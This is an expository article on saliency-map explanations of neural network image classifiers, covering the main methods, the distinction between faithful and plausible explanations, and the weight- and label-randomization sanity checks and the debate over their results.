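# Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Neural Networks After the Saliency-Map Sanity Checks

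## Saliency maps and the two things asked of an explanation

A saliency map is an array the size of a neural network's input that scores each pixel or word for its importance to a prediction. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". If the scores are laid over the photograph as colours, with high scores shown as bright patches, and those patches fall on the dog, the picture looks like an explanation of the label. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model. Researchers have also proposed using them to show doctors which part of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis.

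Both uses assume that the map depends on what the network has learned. Between 2017 and 2019 several research groups tested this, and some popular maps barely changed when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

### What a network computes

Most of the networks in these tests are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and returns one number for each class it can recognise. That number is the class score, $S_c(x)$ for class $c$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In between lie layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds constants (its biases) and usually applies a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. With two layers of weights, the whole network is

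$$S(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Deeper networks repeat this pattern, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Convolutional networks, then the usual choice for images, follow it too. Their layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Engineers choose how the layers are arranged, and training then adjusts the weights and biases until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. Whatever a network has learned is therefore stored in the weights and biases.

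The gradient of a class score gives, for each input value, the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the score and working back through the layers to the input. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

### Seven saliency maps

The oldest of the maps is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly, a linear score $S_c(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the gradient. The gradient map is therefore

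$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

A saliency map is meant to show the pixels where a small change would move the class score most. To display the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs of the gradients and kept the largest value among each pixel's three colour channels.

A slope is not yet a contribution, though. Take a score of $3x_1+0.1x_2$ with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=50$. The first input has by far the steeper slope and adds nothing to the score, while the second adds 5. Gradient times input corrects for this by multiplying each slope by the value of the input ($\odot$ means entry by entry):

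$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Because of the multiplication, a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of 0. If black is encoded as 0, the saliency map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

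Both maps also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-ReLU example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb is over by $x=1$. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, and so is the importance that a gradient map assigns to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input such as a black image that stands for the absence of features, to the actual input:

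$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the average slope is ½ and the distance travelled is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which is the whole change. The scores always add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(\bar{x})$, a property known as completeness. The method is meant to divide exactly that difference among the pixels.

Guided backpropagation keeps the gradient map but changes the rule at each ReLU. If $z$ is the ReLU's input and $R$ the signal arriving from above on the way back, the signal that continues downward is

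$$R' = \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]\cdot R ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Ordinary backpropagation has only the first condition. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the second to block signals from neurons that lower the activation under study, and they got much cleaner pictures for it. The result is no longer a true gradient of anything, as they acknowledge.

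Grad-CAM works at a coarser grain. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid of activations showing where in the image the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to parts of objects and the grid still preserves rough position. They average the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, and use the averages as weights in a sum:

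$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Its purpose is to locate the region that supports one class in particular, the cat and not the dog beside it. In the networks they used, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells. To recover fine detail, they stretch it to the size of the image and multiply it by the guided backpropagation map, which gives guided Grad-CAM:

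$$E_{\text{guided Grad-CAM}}=E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\odot E_{\text{guided backprop}} .$$

SmoothGrad, finally, is a wrapper that fits around any map $E$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and average:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{E(x+\varepsilon_1)+E(x+\varepsilon_2)+\dots+E(x+\varepsilon_n)}{n}.$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, with one value per pixel value. The aim is to remove the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. About 50 copies were enough.

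### Choosing a map by its looks

For a single prediction, these formulas can produce seven different maps, and nobody had a correct map to compare them with. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) observe in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that identifying the correct map would require full knowledge of how the model reaches its decision, which would make the map unnecessary.

Requiring the scores to add up correctly doesn't single out one explanation either. An image of 50,000 pixels needs 50,000 scores, and a single class score can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. Sundararajan and colleagues give a two-input example in which the output is the smaller input. When the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input, because that input determines the minimum. A rival rule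 from the economics of cost-sharing assigns half to each. Both satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

They had looked for an experiment to settle such questions and found none they trusted. Scrambling the pixels that a map ranks highest may lower the score only because the network wasn't trained on scrambled images. Another test checks whether the map's high scores fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may properly use the background, such as a leaf when the label is a butterfly. So they reasoned instead from axioms, properties such as completeness that any good map should have. Axioms can rule out maps, but, as Wang and colleagues caution, they can't guarantee that a map satisfying them is useful.

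Researchers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation for its sharper images, and Shrikumar and colleagues printed maps side by side to show that multiplying by the input improved them. Smilkov and colleagues said they could only judge by eye because they had no ground truth. They inspected 200 images to see whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether they moved when the class in question changed, for example from a monkey to a spoon. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels their method removes might be central to the network's decision, in which case the speckled map would be accurate. They conjectured that the speckle more likely came from meaningless local jumps in the gradients.

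Chaszczewicz (2023) writes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that none of these methods had a quantitative evaluation at the time. That is a little too strong, because Grad-CAM had one. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between the resulting map and each method's map. Rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the inputs, on a scale from -1 to 1. Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.261, Grad-CAM 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168. Their two methods scored highest, but all three correlations are low.

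In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, the more attractive maps carried less information about the class they were meant to explain. Online workers shown a map for one of two objects in a photograph named the right object 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution, an older method whose maps the researchers considered less attractive.

### Faithful and plausible

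Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In an invented example, a network classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy. Most of the pneumonia images in its training set came from one hospital, whose machines print a small marker in the corner of every film. The trained network raises its pneumonia score whenever the marker is present, and the lungs hardly affect the score. A saliency method applied to a pneumonia prediction nevertheless highlights the lungs. The map is plausible because a doctor would also look at the lungs, but it is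 unfaithful because the network relied mainly on the marker.

Changing what the network uses, or what the map highlights, gives the other combinations:

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The network uses the lungs and the map highlights the lungs. The doctor trusts it, with reason. | The network uses the marker and the map highlights the marker. The doctor is puzzled and finds the fault. |
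| **Unfaithful** | The network uses the marker and the map highlights the lungs. The doctor trusts it and misses the fault. | The network uses the marker and the map highlights specks around the shoulder. The doctor ignores the map. |

The plausible but unfaithful map is the one that misleads, because it looks the same to the doctor as the faithful map of a sound network. The doctor cannot tell the two apart by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

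By contrast, a faithful map that looks wrong can be very useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are poor grounds for labeling someone a nurse, and this pointed to the fault. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is some evidence that the map correctly showed what the network was using.

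### The order of events

SmoothGrad was four months old when the first of these papers appeared.

- **October 2017:** Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, change maps drastically by altering images imperceptibly, while the predicted label stays the same.
- **November 2017:** Kindermans and colleagues add a constant to every input, adjust the network so that no prediction changes, and find that some maps change anyway.
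- **2018:** Nie, Zhang and Patel argue mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.
- **2018:** Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compare the maps of trained networks with those of networks that have random weights or learned from shuffled labels.
- **2019:** Jain and Wallace extend the doubts to language models, where people had been reading attention weights (the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each word) as explanations.
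- **2019:** Serrano and Smith find that deleting the words with the largest gradients flips a model's decision more easily than deleting those with the most attention, in Chaszczewicz's summary.
- **2019:** Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that Jain and Wallace's experiments do not show that attention fails as an explanation.

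## Randomizing a network's weights and its training labels

Researchers had no correct map to compare a saliency map with, but they could still test whether it depended on the network's training. They could make a map for a trained network, erase what the network had learned, and make the map again for the same image. If the two maps looked alike, the first could not have depended much on the training.

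Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this comparison in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They mainly tested Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories, but also used two small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers, one layer or block of layers at a time, starting at the output end. After each step, they recomputed the maps for 200 images and measured their rank correlation with the original maps.

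Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. For gradient maps and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first, then held steady while the researchers randomized the middle of the network. They concluded more broadly that explanations of this kind are "both visually and quantitatively similar" for random and trained networks. They suspected that the maps mostly reflect low-level features of the image, which a convolutional network picks up even with random weights.

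### Black pixels and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, disagreed. In *A Note About*, they attributed the result for their method to how Adebayo and colleagues had measured similarity. Adebayo and colleagues had dropped the signs of the scores before computing the rank correlation and had included every pixel, even those that score zero in any network.

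With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the network's weights are, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two networks' maps for the same image agree exactly on about four fifths of their entries.

A small example shows how much this inflates the rank correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. One network's map gives the other two pixels scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another network's map gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The maps rank these two pixels in opposite orders, and no other pixels' scores could differ. The rank correlation is still 0.975, because in both maps the eight black pixels tie for the lowest ranks and the other two take the highest.

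The same thing happens in larger images. If two unrelated maps share a fraction $p$ of zeros and have positive scores everywhere else, their expected rank correlation is approximately

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2},$$

which gives 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly reached the same point by simulation. They took random positive lists of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST image, and got a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero in both. For integrated gradients on MNIST, Adebayo and colleagues had found a correlation of nearly 1. With so many shared zeros and no signs, they would have found that for almost any pair of networks.

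Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the measurement on 50 MNIST images, this time counting only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer and settled at around 0.4.

The correlation is still 0.4, even though the random network has nothing in common with the trained one, because both maps contain the image as a factor. A bright pixel tends to get a larger score than a dim one, whatever slope it is multiplied by. To measure this effect alone, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by pairs of random vectors and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The similarity that remained in the real maps was about what the image produces by itself.

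When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0, even with the black pixels included. In a signed ranking, the zeros sit between the negative and positive scores, so agreement on them no longer raises the correlation, and the signs of the other pixels' scores had become unrelated.

Dropping the signs also affects the pictures. When Sundararajan and Taly coloured positive and negative scores differently, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from one colour to the other as they randomized the network. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes of the digit, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the scores, which completeness ties to the class score, also shrank towards zero as randomization destroyed the network's response to the digit. The pictures don't show this because the display software rescales every map to the full range of brightness, so a map with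 tiny scores looks as strong as one with large scores.

Sundararajan and Taly had examined only one method on one dataset, though they thought the problem probably extended to others. They argued that this experiment had failed to show that saliency maps are untrustworthy, not that the maps are trustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that someone should study how viewers interpret the difference between a random network's map and a real one.

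They were right that a correlation of nearly 1 on MNIST is no evidence about integrated gradients. But the remaining 0.4 comes from the image, not from a careless choice of measure. The image is a factor in the map, and someone looking at the map sees it there.

### The weight test in full

In December 2018, Adebayo and colleagues, with two more co-authors, presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. This paper replaced the workshop paper, answered the objection, and set out the weight randomization test in the form others have used since.

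The gradient map of a linear score consists of its weights, so anyone who changes the weights changes the map. For a deep network one has to try it, and the main version of the test goes from the top layer downward:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that produces the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map of the same image again and measure how similar it is to the original.
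4. Randomize the next layer down as well, leaving the layers above it random, and measure again. Continue until every layer is random.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. On Inception v3 they did it in 17 steps, one for each block, replacing the weights, biases and other trained values at every step. They drew the random numbers from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

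When cascading randomization reaches the lower layers, all the layers above them are already random, so a change in the map can't be attributed to one layer. The other version of the test therefore randomizes each layer separately, keeping the trained weights in all the others.

Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues tested a small convolutional network and a small network without convolutions. They trained both kinds on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. On MNIST, the convolutional network labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly and the other 98.7%, so both had learned a lot that randomization could destroy.

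They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one with the signs of the scores and one without. The third was structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two pictures $a$ and $b$ patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)} .$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average values in the patch, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ the variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Averaged over all patches, the measure is 1 for identical pictures. The fourth was a correlation between histograms of gradients. Such a histogram records, for each small cell of a picture, the directions in which the brightness changes, and so captures the outlines in it. (These are gradients across the picture and have nothing to do with the gradient of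 a class score.)

They compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise to see how unrelated pictures score. For gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A high value therefore means that two maps have something in common, but what they share might come from the photograph rather than the network.

Adebayo and colleagues also checked that possibility. In an experiment much like Sundararajan and Taly's, they multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of random vectors and found that the photograph dominated the product, so the products stayed similar even when the random vectors were very different.

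### Which maps passed

The verdicts were no longer the same for every method:

| Saliency map | What happened as the weights became random | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changed | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed | Fail |
| Gradient times input | The object stayed visible, but the signs became unrelated | Mixed |
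| Integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs became unrelated | Mixed |

The objection changed how Adebayo and colleagues presented the mixed results. They now reported the signed rank correlation, which, as Sundararajan and Taly had found, went to zero for integrated gradients and gradient times input almost as soon as the top layers were random. They also printed maps with positive and negative scores in different colours. They computed SSIM and the histogram measure only on ImageNet photographs, to avoid what they called the "somewhat artificial structure" of the small pictures. They didn't adopt the proposal to leave out the pixels that score zero.

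In the main illustration of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", a photograph of a junco (a small bird), integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird after many blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure also stayed high. Shared black pixels can't easily explain this, because few photographs have a solid black background. An engineer comparing the maps from before and after randomization would see the same bird in both and could easily miss that the signs had changed.

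Both sides could therefore be right, because they were judging different things. The signed numbers that integrated gradients computes depend on the weights, but the picture people usually make from them, which leaves out the signs, depends on the weights much less. The signed correlation is some reassurance for engineers who feed the scores into another program, but little for a doctor looking at a coloured scan.

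To separate the effect of the gradients from that of the multiplier, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascading test on an Inception network with ordinary integrated gradients and with a version that leaves out the multiplication by $x-\bar{x}$. The rank correlation was close to zero for both once the last layer was random. But the SSIM of the version without the multiplier was about half that of the ordinary one, and its maps looked random from the third randomized layer on, while the ordinary maps still showed the image. On text, however, both versions changed with the weights of BERT, a language model that they had trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Such a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores over that list lets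 positive and negative values cancel, so little of the multiplier's pattern survives.

The passes also need careful interpretation. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of gradient maps fell along the same curve as those of gradient times input and integrated gradients, the two methods with mixed results. By that measure alone, the gradient map did no better than they did. Grad-CAM changed visibly, but its SSIM stayed near the top, close to the values for guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which failed. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for passing, so each verdict is a judgment based on several measures and on looking at the maps.

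Randomizing one layer at a time gave much the same results as the cascade. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost unchanged whichever layer was random, and gradient times input and integrated gradients kept the structure of the image. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirms this for gradient times input on VGG-19, another convolutional classifier, where the bird in the test photograph remained visible whichever layer was random.

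### A correction to the strongest result

In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues explain that the guided backpropagation map ignores the weights of the higher layers but becomes distorted once the lower layers are random. They add that even with every layer random, the map still looks very much like the input image. They had first reported, wrongly, that the map showed no change on any network or dataset.

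A reviewer of the manuscript that Adebayo and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS had earlier noticed a problem with a related method, guided Grad-CAM. Its maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. A guided Grad-CAM map is the product of the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, so it must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. In the top left corner of one example, the Grad-CAM map was zero but the printed guided Grad-CAM map was not.

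The corrected result is weaker, but it is still strong evidence against using guided backpropagation to explain a prediction. The top layers turn features from the lower layers into class scores. A map that stays the same when those top layers are randomized can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

The correction is a reason to be more cautious about one of the paper's most striking pictures. Adebayo and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from two networks, one trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and the other completely random. The maps were virtually indistinguishable. But this comparison randomized the lower layers along with the rest, and that is when distortion appears, according to the correction.

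### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is a crude comparison, because nobody would deploy one. The label randomization test instead compares two trained networks with the same architecture. One learns from the true labels, and the other learns from the same data with the labels shuffled, so a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7.

Large networks can fit training data even when the labels are shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. Since these labels have no connection with what the images show, a network can do this only by memorizing each image's label. On new images its accuracy is no better than guessing, about one in ten for ten classes. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the saliency maps for the same test images from networks trained on shuffled labels and on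 true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the label-randomization test only on the small networks, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into less connected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly too, but a viewer might not find them suspicious. For an image of a 0, the network trained on shuffled labels still produced positive scores across most of the digit.

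With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst judging by eye could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, where the black background scores zero for both networks, so the digit stands out automatically. The clothing pictures showed similar effects.

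The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test because a network that has memorized shuffled labels, unlike one with random weights, has learned to tell thousands of images apart. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features useful for recognizing an image may also be useful for memorizing it. The maps for networks trained on true and shuffled labels could then look alike because both networks rely on the same strokes. The reviewer still expected some difference, and after reading the reply still wanted a fuller discussion of the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued more broadly that the choice of images and tasks confounds the results.

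### The argument from invariance

Both tests rest on one piece of reasoning. An explanation method is invariant to a change if the change leaves its maps as they were. In symbols, let $S$ be a network, $T(S)$ the network after some change $T$, and $E(x;S)$ the map that a method produces for an image $x$. The method is invariant to $T$ if

$$E(x;T(S))=E(x;S)\quad\text{for every image } x.$$

Some questions, such as whether the network can recognize birds, have different answers for $S$ and $T(S)$. A method that is invariant to $T$ produces the same maps for both, so a viewer who relies only on the maps, however skilled, must give the same answer in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Such a method therefore can't help with a task that depends on something $T$ alters.

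Suppose the engineers of the invented X-ray network, which recognizes pneumonia by a hospital's marker, retrain it on better data until it relies on the lungs. Retraining changes the network's weights and biases but not its architecture. An explanation method that ignores the weights and biases would therefore give the doctor the same map before and after the repair. That map might look reasonable, but it would be useless for finding the fault.

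Shuffling labels supports a similar argument about the data. Adebayo and colleagues imagine assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random and training a network on the result. If its explanations match those of a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they contain no information about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

Whether a map that ignores both the weights and the training data is useful depends on the task. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that such a map may still carry information about the architecture, since the arrangement of the layers alone shapes how a network responds to an image. The map would be suitable for a task that requires only information about the architecture, but not for debugging a trained model.

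Real maps rarely stay exactly the same when the weights are randomized, so in practice the argument is a matter of degree. If a map changes a little, it contains a little information about the weights, which matters only if the person or program using the map can detect it. The dispute over signs was important because a change of sign is visible in the numbers but not in a picture that shows only their absolute values.

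The weight test is easy to adopt because it needs no retraining and no correct map for comparison. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a newer kind of image classifier, randomizing the layers and comparing the maps by correlation.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An unchanged map can still look like a good explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this with an edge detector. This is an old image-processing tool that marks the places where brightness changes sharply. The Sobel detector, a common kind, slides two small grids of fixed numbers across the image. One of them is

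$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which subtracts the brightness to the left of a pixel from the brightness to its right. The other does the same for above and below. On a patch of even colour the result is zero, and at the outline of an object it is large. Nobody trains these numbers, and no classifier is involved. An edge detector is therefore invariant to every change in a network's weights or training labels.

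Adebayo and colleagues placed an edge detector's output beside the saliency maps of three photographs, showing a junco, some corn and a terrier. Several of the maps closely resembled it. Those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar by SSIM and also changed least under randomization.

The edge detector produces an outline of a bird without any access to the network. Yet someone who sees such an outline next to the label "junco" may well conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. The viewer already knows where the bird is, sees it highlighted, and takes the highlighting as an explanation of the prediction.

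They also multiplied each photograph by the edge detector's output, blacking out everything except the edges, and recomputed the saliency maps. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones, so most of what those maps showed apparently came from the edges in the photograph.

The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper found the resemblance between saliency maps and an edge detector's output less convincing. One remarked that neural networks also process edges and shapes, so a faithful map might look like an edge detector's output. Another found the two only somewhat similar and suggested that the differences could come from the model. These objections weaken the side-by-side pictures as evidence, because a map can resemble edges and still be faithful. If a network recognizes juncos by their outline, its map should show the outline. But if the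 same outline remains after the top layers' weights are randomized, it can't be evidence of how the trained network used that outline.

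## Why some saliency maps look right whatever the network has learned

A photograph of a bird already contains the bird's outline, so a saliency method can reproduce it without using anything the network has learned. Guided backpropagation does this by discarding negative signals, while gradient-times-input and integrated gradients do it by multiplying by the image. Convolution can also produce outlines by itself, even with a single random filter.

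### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation computes in a network that has learned nothing. Their network has three layers: the input, one convolutional layer and an output layer. The convolutional layer compares each small patch $y_j$ of the image with $N$ filters $w_i$, and the class score is a weighted sum of the responses:

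$$S_c(x)=\sum_j\sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j).$$

Every filter entry and every output weight $v_{ij}$ is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. On the way back, each $v_{ij}$ is the signal that arrives at a ReLU. Patch $j$ therefore adds the following to the gradient map and to the guided backpropagation map:

$$g_j=\sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,w_i,\qquad g_j^{\text{guided}}=\sum_i \max(v_{ij},0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,w_i .$$

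Both are weighted sums of the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally often, but the ones that respond to a patch all lie on the patch's side. When they are averaged, their sideways parts cancel and the remainder points along the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Take a two-pixel patch, (1, 0), and four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two filters respond to the patch, and their average is (1, 0), the same as the patch.

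The signs of the signals make the difference between the two maps. Suppose the network contains each of these filters twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. In the gradient map every filter cancels its twin, and nothing is left. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative twins, so the sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and the patch reappears. In the random network, the positive signals that remain average $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ once the deleted ones count as zero, which gives

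$$g_j^{\text{guided}}\approx\frac{N s^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

Putting the patches back in their places yields approximately the original image. (Dividing by $\lVert y_j\rVert$ brightens dim regions somewhat. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same norm.) The formula no longer contains the class $c$, so the map is nearly the same for every class. In the plain gradient map, the signals average to zero and only random noise remains.

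The averaging works only if there are many more filters than values in a patch. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A network without convolutions has no small patches, because each neuron receives the whole image. When Nie and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a photograph of a tabby cat, it produced a recognizable cat from a random convolutional layer with 256 filters, but only noise from a random fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller picture, a fully connected layer gave a worse result than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

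Deconvolution, the older method, discards negative signals on the backward pass, regardless of whether the ReLU was active on the forward pass. It therefore adds up all the filters, including those that didn't respond, and their average is zero. In the random three-layer network it produced noise, but its map showed the cat once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, and on the backward pass only the position that held this value receives a signal. That position usually had an active ReLU, so pooling mostly limits the signal to positions with active ReLUs. The exceptions may explain the odd textures in deconvolution maps.

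### What changes in a trained network

The derivation does not carry over directly to trained networks, because their filters no longer point in all directions. Most first-layer filters detect edges. A patch without edges may activate none of them, in which case it leaves nothing in the map. Higher convolutional layers remove further patches. Nie and colleagues describe the result as partial recovery of the image.

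Nie and colleagues also argue that the surviving patches are the same for every class. In VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 16 layers of weights, the convolutional layers feed into fully connected ones. If guided backpropagation produces roughly the same picture from every neuron in the first fully connected layer, any positively weighted sum of these pictures looks the same too, whichever class supplies the weights. As evidence, they show that two randomly chosen neurons have very similar histograms of weights. This is weak support, because two neurons can have the same histogram even if their weights are arranged completely differently.

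Their experiments on the trained VGG-16 are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than the guided backpropagation or deconvolution maps did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network labelled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two barely changed.

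They also loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, loading the rest made almost no difference. This agrees with the corrected result of Adebayo and colleagues, in which the map does not depend on the higher layers but becomes distorted when the lower ones are random.

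A guided backpropagation map can carry some information about a trained network, because the trained convolutional weights determine which image patches remain in the map. In a side-by-side comparison, guided backpropagation removed some background that a simple edge detector kept, and on some tasks the map does track the model. Nie and colleagues' conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is therefore too strong for trained networks. But the map carries very little information about why the network preferred one class to another.

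### Other modified backward rules

Guided backpropagation belongs to a family of methods that replace the gradient with another signal, often called relevance. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight of these methods in *When Explanations Lie* and found that seven ignore the later layers. Several of the seven do so for a different reason than the one Nie and colleagues found.

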